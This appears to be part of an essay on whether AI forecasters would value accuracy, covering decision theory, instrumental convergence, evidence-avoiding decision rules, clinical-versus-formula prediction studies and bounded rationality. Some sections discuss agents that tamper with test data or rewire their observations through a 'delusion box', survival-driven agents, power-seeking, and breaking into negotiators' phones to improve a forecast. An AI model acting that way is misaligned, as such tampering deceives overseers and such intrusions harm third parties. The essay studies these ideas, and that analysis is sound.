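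Good's proof does not cover this case, because what the predictor did yesterday depends on what the agent will know today. The example is contrived, but less so for software than for people, since anyone with a copy of a program can run it to see what it does. The agent would also do much better if it could settle on a plan in the morning and stick to it, because it would keep the 90, hand back one paperclip whatever it learned, and finish with 99.

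### What different goals have in common

Good's proof doesn't depend on what the agent wants, so the 100 could stand for money, lives or paperclips. This makes accurate belief a candidate for what the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) called a convergent instrumental goal, which is a goal that would help an agent achieve many different final goals (things it wants for their own sake) in many different situations. Steve Omohundro had made a similar argument about advanced AI in 2008. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists information among the proposed convergent goals, along with self-preservation, resources and several others.

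An agent can want accurate information as a means to its goals without valuing truth for its own sake. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* compares this to plane passengers, who all have tickets because they wanted to go somewhere. It would be silly to conclude from the tickets that passengers enjoy buying them.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies the same reasoning to curiosity. People enjoy finding things out, and this sometimes benefits them in ways they could not have foreseen, as when someone digs up an odd patch of soil and finds treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a mind without the feeling could learn from such cases too. It could adopt a policy of always investigating strange noises, and of investigating odd patches of soil when that takes little effort. They also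 think that human curiosity is not very well directed. People were long content with the explanation that Thor throws the lightning, and students are often bored by the true explanation.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence would most likely just calculate what information is worth, but they aren't certain. Language models might come to value some useful habits for their own sake, as people have. Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, their argument removes only one reason to expect human-like judgement in an AI, that it would need human feelings to learn well. An AI with no feelings about knowledge could still forecast by hunches if its hunches had a good record.

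An agent that calculates the value of information will also choose not to investigate many questions. Suppose a shipping company should reopen a route if the probability of a ceasefire is above 30%. It has good reason to find out whether the analyst's 40% or the computer system's 27% is more accurate. A more cautious company that requires 60% would keep the route closed on either forecast, so it has no reason to care which is better for this decision. Improving a forecast is also not always the best way to deal with uncertainty. In an example from Arbital, a traveller has no reason to buy a $20,000 ticket to San Francisco if someone else sells one for $400. Similarly, the company might do better to sign a contract that lets it use either route than to spend the money on forecasting.

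The reasons for accuracy therefore grow with the number and variety of decisions that depend on a belief. A system that advises one company with a 30% threshold needs to know only whether the probability is above or below it, but a system that advises thousands of people with different thresholds, or that doesn't yet know which choices it will face, has reason to estimate probabilities accurately across the whole range. This supports the claim as it applies to general-purpose AI.

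An agent can also lose interest in a question. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence whose only goal is to eat tasty cheesecake. It might use up an entire galaxy trying every plausible recipe. Once it expected almost no improvement from further trials, it might then keep making the best one until the end of time.

### Decision rules that turn down evidence

Good's proof requires the agent to maximise expected utility, and some philosophers think rational agents need not do so. One of them, Lara Buchak, allows an agent to give extra weight to bad outcomes. The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. If the weight equals the probability, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might use the square of the probability instead.

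Such an agent values the original bet at −80 + 0.5² × 180 = −35, so it declines and gets 0. Suppose someone now offers it a free test that is right 75% of the time. After a positive result, it would value the bet at −80 + 0.75² × 180 = 21.25 and would accept. After a negative result, it would decline. Before the test, it therefore expects to lose 80 with a probability of 12.5%, to get 0 with a probability of 50%, and to win 100 with a probability of 37.5%. It values this prospect at

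−80 + 0.875² × 80 + 0.375² × 100 ≈ −4.7

This is worse than the 0 it gets by declining without looking, so it turns down the free test. An expected-utility maximiser would pay up to 17.5 for it.

The agent chooses not to look because there is a 12.5% chance that a false positive will lead it into a losing bet. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Buchak argues that gathering evidence can be irrational when the gains from good evidence don't make up for the risk of misleading evidence. The choice in this example is close. If the test were right 80% of the time, looking would be worth 0.8, and the same agent would look.

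Agents with imprecise probabilities can refuse evidence too. Suppose an agent knows that a coin is fair but has no idea how many of the balls in an urn are black, so it works with every probability of drawing a black ball from 0 to 1. It judges a bet by its worst expected value across this range. A bet that pays 100 on heads and loses 80 on tails is worth 10 to it. Someone who has seen both the coin and the drawn ball offers to tell it whether they "match", meaning heads with a black ball or tails with one that isn't black. If they match, heads is exactly as probable as a black ball, and if they don't, heads is as probable as a ball that isn't black. Both probabilities could be anything from 0 to 1, so either answer would lower the bet's worst expected value to −80. The agent would then decline a bet it now considers worth taking, so it prefers not to be told.

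Philosophers disagree about whether such agents are rational. Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs have argued that only expected-utility maximisers are, and Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, replies that their arguments fail. A forecast about AI depends more on which rule a trained system actually follows. One argument that it would maximise expected utility is that other rules expose an agent to guaranteed losses, so training would penalise those rules and remove them. Tarsney, who assumes expected utility in his own proofs, is sceptical of this argument.

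These agents could avoid the problem by committing to a decision in advance. The cautious agent could run the test and decline the bet whatever the result, which is no worse than refusing the test. The agent with the coin could take the bet whatever it heard. Software may be better able than people to bind itself this way. The cautious agent would no longer avoid evidence, but it would gain nothing from it because it would ignore the test result.

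Risk weighting can also give an agent a reason to misreport its beliefs under the scores from the previous section. Suppose the cautious agent believes that an event is 80% likely and wants a low Brier score. If it reports 80%, its penalty will be 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, which by its own weighting is as bad as a guaranteed penalty of 0.256. If it reports 64%, the equivalent guaranteed penalty falls to 0.230. The Brier score is proper for agents that care about their average score, but this agent doesn't, so it prefers to understate its confidence. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue that, if Buchak's kind of risk avoidance is rational, avoiding evidence can even be commendable from the standpoint of forming good beliefs.

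### When accuracy is the final goal

Making accuracy the AI's final goal, so that it cared about every question for its own sake, might not avoid these complications, because the AI could also become more accurate by making the questions easier. Krueger (2019), in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, considers a program that learns to sort examples into classes. If the classes overlap, even the best possible program will make some mistakes. A program whose final goal was accuracy could do better by tampering with the test so that it contained examples of only one class. Similarly, a weather forecaster with this goal might move to a desert, where the weather is easier to predict.

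Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied ideal agents that consider every environment a computer could simulate. Each agent has a "delusion box", which lets it rewrite its observations before they reach it. An agent that seeks reward uses the box to set its reward to the maximum. It does so by the time its probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r), where r is the reward it expects without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. If r is 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds. An agent that pursues a goal, but recognises success only by its observations, uses the box to show itself the observations that count as success.

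The agent whose goal is to predict its next observation correctly is the most relevant here. It uses the box to feed itself an easily predictable sequence, so its forecasts are excellent by its own standard, but it stops receiving information about the outside world. Ring and Orseau don't always give full proofs of these results, but their arguments are simple enough to be convincing.

Only one of their four agents leaves the box alone. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible, and it would learn nothing from a sequence it wrote itself. This agent is closer to what people have in mind when they imagine an AI devoted to objective accuracy, but it would be an odd forecaster, because it looks for whatever it can't yet predict and has no reason to prefer a discovery about disease to one about the order of cards in a shuffled pack.

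The reward-seeking agent needs accurate beliefs even while it deceives itself, because it falsifies only its reward and still receives other information. When Ring and Orseau allowed the environment to alter the agents' programs, the reward-seeker behaved like an agent whose only aim was to survive, so it had to know about anything that might interfere with it. But an agent that aims only to survive can stop learning too early. If it becomes confident enough that an action would briefly delete its program, it will never try that action again, so it will never find out whether the danger has passed.

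A delusion box, which lets an agent alter its own inputs, appeals only to agents whose goals concern those inputs. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends defining an agent's goals over its model of the world instead. An agent that wants there to be more paperclips, not just to see more of them, will expect the box to produce none. It will also need an accurate model to achieve its goal. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. A goal about the outside world therefore gives an agent a more dependable reason to be accurate than the goal of accuracy does.

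Ignorance still serves some goals better than knowledge does. A reader of detective stories wants to find out who did it, but not at the start. Gallow notes that an agent could prefer not to know what the future holds. An AI could in principle have such preferences, and they would not be irrational however intelligent it was.

### Bribes and useful mistakes

In 2013, the philosopher Hilary Greaves described a different problem with treating accuracy as a final goal. In her example, Emily sees a child in front of her in a garden. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out. The less confident she is that the first child is there, the more likely the others are to come out, and if she is certain that no child is in front of her, they all will.

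If Emily believes what she sees, her best option is to give each of the other ten children a probability of 50%. Her squared errors then add up to 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she could convince herself that the first child isn't there, her total would be only 1, all of it from that child. An agent that wanted only to minimise its squared error would therefore choose the false belief.

Some philosophers who regard accuracy as the aim of belief reply that, if Emily took the bribe, she would also be wrong about many combinations, such as "the first child and the second are both in the garden". This helps if she treats all the combinations as possible answers to a single question and uses the Brier score, because her penalty is then 2 for taking the bribe and about 1 for being honest. It doesn't help with the log score, which gives the same total whether she scores the combinations or each child separately.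 She expects a log score of −6.9 if she is honest, but a better one, −4.3, if she lowers her belief that the first child is there to 10%, because each of the others then has a 95% chance of coming out.

An agent that values accuracy only as a means can weigh beliefs by what it needs them for. If Emily is about to ride a bicycle across the garden, an accurate belief about the child in front of her matters more than accurate beliefs about the ten in the summerhouse, so she should not give up the first to gain the others. Such trade-offs arise only when a belief affects the facts, as it can when other people see a forecast and react to it.

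Evolution may have produced some useful false beliefs. In 2009, the psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett examined apparent examples and set many of them aside. They found positive illusions most convincing, such as people's tendency to think rather too well of themselves. If such a belief makes someone try harder or recover faster, it can do more good than harm even though it is false.

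In one apparent example, a decision rule makes mistaken beliefs useful. Suppose that fleeing from a rustle in the grass does an animal 1 unit of harm, while staying when there is a snake does 100. The animal should flee whenever the probability of a snake is above 1%. If it weighs harms separately from probabilities, it can flee while correctly believing that there is almost certainly no snake. But if it flees only when it thinks there is a snake, it does better by thinking there is one far more often than there is, because its false beliefs make up for its crude decision rule.

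An AI that keeps its probabilities separate from its values does not need inaccurate beliefs to act well. There is some evidence that capable language models do this, because Smolin and Wilder could predict most of a model's stated probabilities, decisions and bets from a single number. If a system does not separate its beliefs from its actions in this way, rewarding its actions could distort its beliefs.

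### Whether capable systems have to become rational

The arguments so far concern agents that already have goals and choose by a consistent rule. Omohundro expected AI systems to become more like this. Krueger calls the idea "convergent rationality" and suspects that it is wrong as a general claim. He thinks that a partly rational agent may improve itself only up to a limit, just as someone who keeps adding 1 to a number never reaches infinity. Developers can also build in limits, for instance by making a system short-sighted or giving it a fixed and mistaken model of its surroundings. In his view, more computing power and information make machine-learning systems more intelligent, but not necessarily more rational.

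His main evidence is the sorting program. In his experience, ordinary learning programs don't tamper with their test data even when they have the opportunity. He thinks the best opposing argument is that the simplest solution to a complicated enough task may be a process that pursues its own goals, so training could produce one without anybody intending it. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that convergence holds only to the extent that people build goal-directed systems. Shah expected people to build them because they are useful, but he didn't think this was necessary and gave Google Maps as a counterexample.

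Krueger wrote in 2019, before developers routinely had language models search, plan and act over many steps, so his observation about ordinary learning programs may not apply to today's agents. His distinction still matters for forecasting. Training made the sorting program accurate without giving it accuracy as a goal, and the program is more trustworthy because it has no goal that tampering would serve. A mapping program can likewise estimate arrival times very well without having any goals. Accurate forecasts from systems like these depend on training and don't require the second premise. But a system without such goals will look for further evidence only if its training or instructions lead it to, whereas an agent that needs the answer has a reason to look even when nobody told it to.

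### Whether objections about power apply to accuracy

Most of the debate about convergent goals is over whether AI would seek power, and critics have found gaps in the case that it would. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claims that power would help agents reach many different goals, that agents are likely to pursue it, and that they are likely to pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. He thinks the usual arguments don't establish the last claim, which is the one that worries people. For example, money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it because he also cares about other things.

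The first claim has stronger support for accuracy than for power, because Good's theorem proves it for accuracy under stated conditions. The third claim isn't needed, because an AI can put accuracy before human-style judgement without sacrificing everything else for it. It only has to prefer the more accurate forecast when the two conflict on a question that matters to it.

Gallow objects that an agent may not pursue something just because it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help him, he says, but he is unlikely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the chance of failure. To find out what an agent would pursue, he supposes that its desires are a random selection from all possible desires. If two acts have different expected consequences, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. He finds a bias towards preserving its desires, but none towards improving its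 own thinking.

This result depends on letting the agent's desires range over everything, including how it gets what it wants. An agent chosen in this way might hate looking at evidence as easily as the colour green. If it doesn't care about the act of looking itself, Good's theorem applies again, and free evidence is at least as good as none for every set of desires, not just for most. Because the theorem applies to each agent separately, it also answers one of Thorstad's complaints about the mathematical results on power, that facts about what most possible agents would do reveal little about any particular one.

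Even an agent with random desires may be slightly biased towards looking at evidence before it acts. Gallow finds that random desires favour acts that leave more choices open later. An agent that looks at a test result before deciding on a bet has four plans available: always bet, never bet, bet only after a positive result, or bet only after a negative one. Without the test, it has just the first two. But Gallow also finds that random desires favour acts that leave less to chance. This is a reason against looking, because an agent that is about to look doesn't yet know what it will do.

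Gallow's objection applies to an AI that considers rebuilding itself to become a better forecaster. An agent can ignore a test result, which is why free evidence can't hurt it. But it can't ignore a change to its own reasoning in the same way, and it may not be able to predict what it will do afterwards. Good's proof about free evidence therefore doesn't cover this kind of change.

Tarsney shows that an agent's options can't always be ranked by power unless one knows its final goals, and the same is true of ranking sources of evidence by usefulness. A complete archive is better than half of the same archive for any agent that can search it without using time or other resources. But whether records of troop movements are better than records of grain prices depends on what the agent has to decide. If reading takes time, two AIs with different goals will read different things, and they may then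 give different forecasts of the same ceasefire even if both reason perfectly.

Thorstad's bank example also applies to any AI with more than one goal. The surest way to improve a forecast of a ceasefire might be to break into the negotiators' phones. An AI that also cared about privacy, or about the talks succeeding, could reasonably refuse and accept a less accurate forecast.

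## What happens when human judgement competes with a formula

An AI that puts accuracy first still has to choose how to make its forecasts. The third premise is that explicit analysis will beat human-style judgement if there is plenty of data. Psychologists have tested a version of this idea since the 1950s. In a typical study, a clinician and a formula get the same information, such as test scores and case histories, about the same people. Each predicts something that researchers can check later, such as who will break parole. The clinician weighs each case as a whole, while the formula combines the facts in a fixed way.

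In 1954, Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of a formula and found none in which the clinicians did better. In the 1990s, Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and found that the formula did at least as well in almost all of them. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially more accurate in 33 to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6 to 16%. In about half, the two were about equally accurate.

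So the usual summary, that formulas beat experts, is a little too strong. They rarely lose, and often the expert simply adds nothing.

### Why formulas rarely lose

People seem to be worse at combining information than at finding it. Kuncel and colleagues (2013) drew this conclusion from earlier reviews, in which using a formula at all mattered much more than which one researchers used.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, showed that a formula can improve on an expert's judgement without using any extra information. Clinicians had used a personality test to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a linear model, which multiplies each test score by a weight and adds up the results. He chose the weights to predict the clinician's judgements, not the true diagnoses, so the model reflected only how that clinician tended to judge. Yet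 he found that the models were generally more accurate than the clinicians, even when he built a model from a small set of cases and tested it on new ones.

The likely reason is that people apply their own rules inconsistently. Suppose a judge's ratings have a correlation of c with her model's predictions. Her accuracy, measured as the correlation between her ratings and the outcomes, is then

r(judge) = c × r(model) + √(1 − c²) × r(rest)

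where "rest" is the part of her ratings that the model can't reproduce. Say that c is 0.75 and the model's accuracy is 0.40. If the rest comes only from tiredness and mood, r(rest) is zero and the judge's accuracy is 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30. But if the rest contains some real insight, she can catch up, and she overtakes her model once r(rest) is above about 0.15.

Goldberg's clinicians did have some insight that a linear model didn't capture. The parts of their judgements that his models couldn't predict were somewhat related to the parts of the true diagnoses that a linear model couldn't predict. But this insight usually wasn't enough to make up for their inconsistency.

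*The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979) presented evidence that linear models predict numerical outcomes, such as students' grades, better than clinical intuition does, even when someone picks the weights by intuition or makes them all equal. To see why, suppose two uncorrelated facts predict an outcome, and the best formula gives one of them twice the weight of the other. The predictions of a formula that weights them equally have a correlation of 0.95 with those of the best formula. If the two facts have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, as test scores often do, this rises to 0.98. Most of the accuracy comes from choosing relevant facts and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction.

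The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude that experts would sometimes do better to defer to a formula that a smart eight-year-old could calculate, though they add that discovering such a formula takes some expertise. Human judgement therefore still plays a part in these studies, because people decided what the formula should count.

### Bias, information and noise

A forecast can go wrong because the forecaster consistently errs in one direction, lacks relevant facts, or reacts to things unrelated to the outcome. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a game in which forecasters give the probability that two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. The expected Brier scores below follow from the paper's examples.

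| Forecaster | Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | 25% | 0.188 |
| Wrongly thinks that it lands heads 60% of the time (bias) | 36% | 0.200 |
| Hears the result of the first toss (information) | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| Hears the result of an unrelated toss and takes it for the first (noise) | 0% or 50% | 0.250 |

The last two forecasters give the same answers equally often, so we can tell only from the outcomes that one is well informed and the other is misled by an irrelevant coin.

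Satopää and colleagues estimated noise, bias and information for volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, using their forecasts from 30 days before each question resolved. For the less accurate groups in their comparisons, removing all noise would have cut the Brier score by about half. Removing bias would have cut it by roughly another quarter, and complete information would have removed the rest. The project's training module was meant to correct biases, but for people working alone nearly all of its benefit came from reducing noise.

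Low noise also explained much of the success of superforecasters, the 2% of participants with the best records each year. Their noise level on the model's scale was 0.28, compared with 1.02 for untrained people working alone. They were better informed too, scoring 0.60 compared with 0.32 on a scale where 1 would mean knowing everything.

These estimates depend on what counts as noise. Satopää and colleagues count overconfidence as noise, though many psychologists would call it a bias, and they can't completely rule out that some of the noise they measure is systematic error that the model missed. Still, the split helps explain the older findings. Goldberg's models removed a clinician's noise but kept her biases and blind spots. A formula that researchers fit to actual outcomes can also remove much of the bias. Neither adds information, so a formula predicts better than a person when the noise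 and bias it removes would reduce accuracy more than the facts it ignores would improve it.

Averaging several judgements can also remove noise. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, a follow-up by the same researchers, found that simply averaging people's forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise. An AI could forecast the same question a hundred times by holistic judgement and take the average. This would give it much of the advantage that Goldberg's models had over clinicians, without any formula, though it would not correct a mistake that the AI makes every time. Because an AI could do this, the long record of formulas beating people is weaker evidence that a formula would beat an AI's own judgement.

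### The broken leg

Meehl himself described the best-known case in which a person should overrule a formula. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema, but a clinician knows that he has just broken his leg, so she can confidently predict that he will stay at home. No statistician would have included broken legs in the formula, because they were too rare in the data.

Judgement should also have an advantage in new situations, such as the first election under a new voting system, where there may be no past cases from which to estimate a formula's weights. It should help, too, when people on the spot know things that nobody has recorded. For example, a parole officer may have heard that a prisoner has a job offer from his brother.

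The usual reply is that people too often think they have found an exception to the formula. According to the encyclopedia article *Paul E. Meehl*, Meehl thought that mental health professionals rarely have facts as clear as a broken leg, and so can rarely justify setting aside a valid formula. In 1966, the psychologist Jack Sawyer reviewed studies in which clinicians had information that the formula lacked, such as interviews, and still found no evidence that the clinicians predicted better.

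Suppose a formula makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and gets 80 right. An expert overrules it 20 times. In five of these cases she has spotted a real broken leg, a decisive fact the formula leaves out, and she corrects its mistake. In the other 15, she only thinks she has seen something important. Overruling the formula there spoils 12 right answers and corrects three wrong ones. She ends up with 76 right answers, four fewer than the formula, even though she spotted every broken leg. Overruling the formula helps only if she is right more than half the time when she does it.

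### Judges and bail

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial can see the defendant and hear the lawyers, while a computer program has only the file. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used past decisions to test whether a machine-learning program could still predict more accurately than judges what defendants would do if released.

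This is hard to test because, when the program would have released someone the judge jailed, nobody knows what he would have done. We can't assume he would have behaved like released defendants with similar files, because the judge may have jailed him for a good reason that the file doesn't mention.

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by comparing judges who handled similar cases but differed in strictness. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The program starts with the lenient judge's 90, whose later behaviour is on record, and chooses ten more to jail. The program and the strict judge have then each released 80 people from similar groups. Researchers can compare how those people behaved without guessing how anyone in jail would have behaved.

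The study also simulated a policy of following the program's risk predictions, which required estimating some outcomes that were not observed. The policy could have reduced crime by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or jailed up to about 42% fewer people without increasing crime. Kleinberg and colleagues then had the program predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, and concluded from this that a key problem was that judges treat noise as signal. Judges may have seen some useful facts in court, but what they saw there seems to have misled them more than it helped.

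Another difficulty, which better data would not remove, is that judges may care about more than the outcome the program predicts. A judge might jail a man accused of violence and release someone more likely to steal because she thinks violence is much worse. More crimes would then be committed than under the program's choices, although she had predicted nothing wrongly. The economist Ashesh Rambachan later looked for mistakes in New York City judges' predictions. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports his estimate that at least 20% of the judges systematically misjudged the risk of misconduct. That is a lot of judges, but the estimate doesn't show that most of them were at fault.

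*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tests the broken-leg argument more directly, because the judges it studied could see an algorithm's recommendation and overrule it. When they overruled it, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had overruled it at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Some people can therefore recognise a broken leg, but a court that wants to benefit from their judgement would have to identify them from their records. Confidence is unlikely to be a good enough guide, since the other judges were also confident enough to overrule the algorithm.

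### Thirty ventures

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) compared people's predictions with those of language models instead of formulas. They chose 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. They collected all the predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, before anyone could know how much each project would raise. The models and the people read the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words, which left out how much money had come in so far.

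Each of 19 models made 870 comparisons, pairing each of the 30 projects with every other in both orders. For each pair, the model analysed both projects in writing, then chose the one it expected to raise more. A project's number of wins determined its rank. The same 870 comparisons were split among 346 managers, while three investors with business-school training each ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without digital help.

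| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Share of the top five's money captured |
|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | More than 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 50% |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 85% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | Less than 50% |

The best model put 79% of pairs in the right order. The best investor managed 67% according to the detailed results, although the figure elsewhere in the paper is roughly 60%.

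The last column shows how much money a forecaster's five favourites raised, as a share of what the five most successful projects raised. The managers did badly on the correlation but very well on this measure. They apparently mixed up the mediocre projects but recognised most of the big successes. Someone with money for five projects should have preferred the managers' ranking to the best investor's, so the choice of measure matters as much here as it did for the Brier and log scores.

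Some of the gap between the models and the investors may come from the procedure. Each project's place in a model's ranking depended on 58 comparisons, which averages out much of the noise, while each investor ranked all the projects only once. Picking the best of 19 models after seeing the results also makes that model look better than it is. With so few projects, the difference between the best model and the best investor could be due to chance (p = 0.063), though the difference between the best model and the managers almost certainly isn't (p = 0.001). Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 other projects, but only with models. The models' correlations were somewhat lower, and those that had done well the first time mostly did well again.

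More capable models did not always do better. Anthropic's two Claude models did well on common benchmarks but ranked near the bottom here, and in two model families a smaller model beat a larger one.

Combining the best model's ranking with the best investor's gave a correlation of 0.67, which was worse than the model alone. Combining the two best models gave 0.77, but that improvement was too small to rule out chance. These results are evidence against simply averaging a strong forecaster with a weaker one. Nobody tested whether an investor could have helped by seeing the model's reasoning, or by intervening only when she had information the model lacked, so the results don't show that people can't improve a model's predictions.

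The study doesn't show that explicit analysis beats holistic judgement either, because the models wrote out reasons but used no fixed weights or formula. They judged holistically, as the investors did, and the best models did this better than the investors.

Thirteen of the projects were physical products, and 17 were apps, websites or other software. In the published figures, the simple rule "physical products raise more" has a rank correlation of about 0.63 with the money raised, which is higher than any of the people achieved and not far below the best model. The comparison is unfair because a good rule is easy to find once the outcomes are known. But an investor who had thought of this rule in advance could have predicted better with it than with her own judgement, much as Dawes would have expected.

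### What carries over to world events

In most of these studies, someone had already decided which facts mattered and put them into a file before the person and the formula made their predictions. Someone forecasting a ceasefire has to decide what to look for, and finding the right facts may matter more than combining them. If people are better at finding information than at combining it, as Kuncel and colleagues concluded, these studies tested them on their weaker skill.

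Formulas for parole or bail rely on thousands of similar cases whose outcomes are known, but there are far fewer comparable wars. If a formula's weights are estimated from a few dozen wars, they may mostly reflect chance features of the sample. Equal weights would avoid that problem, but someone would still have to choose which facts to include and which wars to treat as comparable.

In world politics, the people involved also react to one another. A government may delay signing an agreement because it expects its opponent to weaken, whereas Kickstarter's backers have no such opponent. Csaszar and colleagues note that their study did not test strategic reactions, longer periods or greater novelty. Some scholars of business strategy think forecasters in such conditions need new theories about causes, or practical knowledge that nobody can write down, and that AI will therefore do badly. The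 Kickstarter results don't refute them, because the task may have required little of either.

The estimates from the Good Judgment Project suggest that people's forecasts of world events are also very noisy. But these estimates come from comparing people with other people, not with a formula. The evidence therefore gives a forecaster of world events good reason to be consistent, but much less reason to trust a fixed set of weights.

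The analyst who gave a ceasefire a 40% chance may have had good reason to depart from the base rate, because the delegations were quarrelling over wording and a formula would probably not have included that. The best test of her judgement would be her record from the previous times she disagreed with the base rate. But if she had clearly disagreed with it ten times in twenty years and been right six times, that would prove little, because guessing by coin toss would do at least as well 38% of the time.

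## When a shortcut is the efficient way to forecast

The analyst's intuition about the ceasefire took her seconds, while checking it against twenty years of archives might take a month. Comparing the two only on accuracy ignores this difference. Accuracy and efficiency can conflict, though people who expect an AI to forecast by both often treat them as a single aim. Another day of work usually makes a forecast a little more accurate, but that day could have gone to other questions.

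### What a computation is worth

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating each piece of thinking as an act with its own benefits and costs. The value of a computation is the expected gain from making a better choice afterwards, minus the cost of computing. If r is the result of the computation and V(A) is the expected utility of act A, this is

E[ max over A of V(A | r) ] − max over A of V(A) − cost

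This resembles the value of information, except that the agent doesn't have to observe anything new. It may only be working out what its existing evidence implies, which Good's theorem assumes takes no time or effort.

In *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of a chapter by Russell and Wefald, Liu (1999) says an agent shouldn't compute when the gain isn't worth the time or when the result can't make a difference. A result can improve the forecast and still make no difference, as with the cautious shipping company that kept its route closed under either forecast.

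Suppose another company is deciding whether to reopen a route. Reopening gains it 100 if there is a ceasefire and loses it 100 if the war goes on, so it should reopen if the probability of a ceasefire is above 0.5. Its AI currently puts the probability at 0.9, which gives reopening an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80. Another hour of analysis would move the AI's estimate to either 0.8 or 0.97. The company would reopen in both cases, so its expected value is still 80, and the analysis is worth nothing to it even if computing is free.

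The analysis would still make the forecast more accurate. The AI must expect its later probability to average 0.9, which implies chances of about 59% that it ends up at 0.97 and 41% that it ends up at 0.8. Its expected Brier score would therefore improve from 0.090 to about 0.083. An AI would do the analysis if it cared only about accuracy, but not if it cared only about the company's profits.

The answer changes if the analysis could lead to a different choice. Suppose it would move the AI's forecast to 0.95 or, with a chance of 1 in 13, to 0.3. At 0.3, reopening the route has an expected value of −40, so the company would keep it closed and avoid that loss. The analysis is therefore worth about 3 (40/13) before costs, so an hour of it is worth spending if it costs 1 but not if it costs 5.

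Calculating these values can take longer than the analysis itself, because the AI has to consider everything it might find and how likely each result is. If it tried to perfect every decision about its own thinking, it might never make the forecast. In practice it needs a rough rule for when to stop, which is itself a shortcut.

### The best program for a limited machine

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) deals with this problem by evaluating whole programs instead of single computations. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program the machine could run would do better. A designer or a learning process can find such a program in advance, so the program doesn't have to prove that it is optimal while it runs. The paper describes a class of agents for which designers can find bounded-optimal programs efficiently.

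For example, suppose a system has one hour to answer 60 questions. A quick look at a question takes a minute and gives an expected Brier score of 0.20. A thorough analysis takes 20 minutes and gives 0.15. If the system has no time for a question, it answers 50%, which scores 0.25. Analysing three questions thoroughly gives an average of 0.245 over all 60, while taking a quick look at each gives 0.20. Thorough analysis is more accurate on any one question but produces less accurate forecasts overall, so even a system that aims only for accuracy should take the shortcut. On a machine 20 times as fast, it should analyse every question thoroughly.

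*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) applies the same idea to people. It defines the best heuristic, or mental shortcut, as the one with the highest expected utility after a deduction for the time and mental resources it is expected to use. Lieder and Griffiths think people don't have to solve this equation because evolution and learning have already found good solutions to most of the decisions they face. They also think some apparent biases are by-products of those solutions. One analysis they review found that it often makes sense to consider only the one to three most relevant variables.

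Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. In studies of planning, people's mental steps achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time, and matched the best strategy about 55% of the time.

### Anchoring, step by step

People's estimates tend to stay too close to the number they start from, even when they think of that number themselves. Psychologists call this anchoring. For example, Americans asked how long Mars takes to orbit the sun tend to start from the Earth's 365 days and adjust upwards, but not far enough to reach the true figure of 687 days.

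Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman, in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, model the process like this:

1. The person starts with the anchor, 365 days.
2. She considers a random adjustment up or down.
3. If the new number seems more probable to her, she adopts it. If it seems less probable, she adopts it only some of the time. If it seems half as probable as her current number, for instance, she adopts it half the time.
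4. She repeats this until another round would cost more than the improvement she expects from it.

Statisticians use the same procedure to approximate calculations they can't do exactly. If it runs for long enough, the starting number no longer affects the estimate. But the average gap between the estimate and the evidence shrinks by a roughly constant proportion each round, so the early rounds reduce it the most.

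Suppose the gap is 320 days at first and each round removes a fifth of what remains. Round 1 removes 64 days, round 9 removes about 11, and round 10 would remove less than 9. If the effort of a round is as bad for her as an error of 10 days, she should stop after round 9, even though her estimate is still about 43 days too low on average and she knows enough to improve it.

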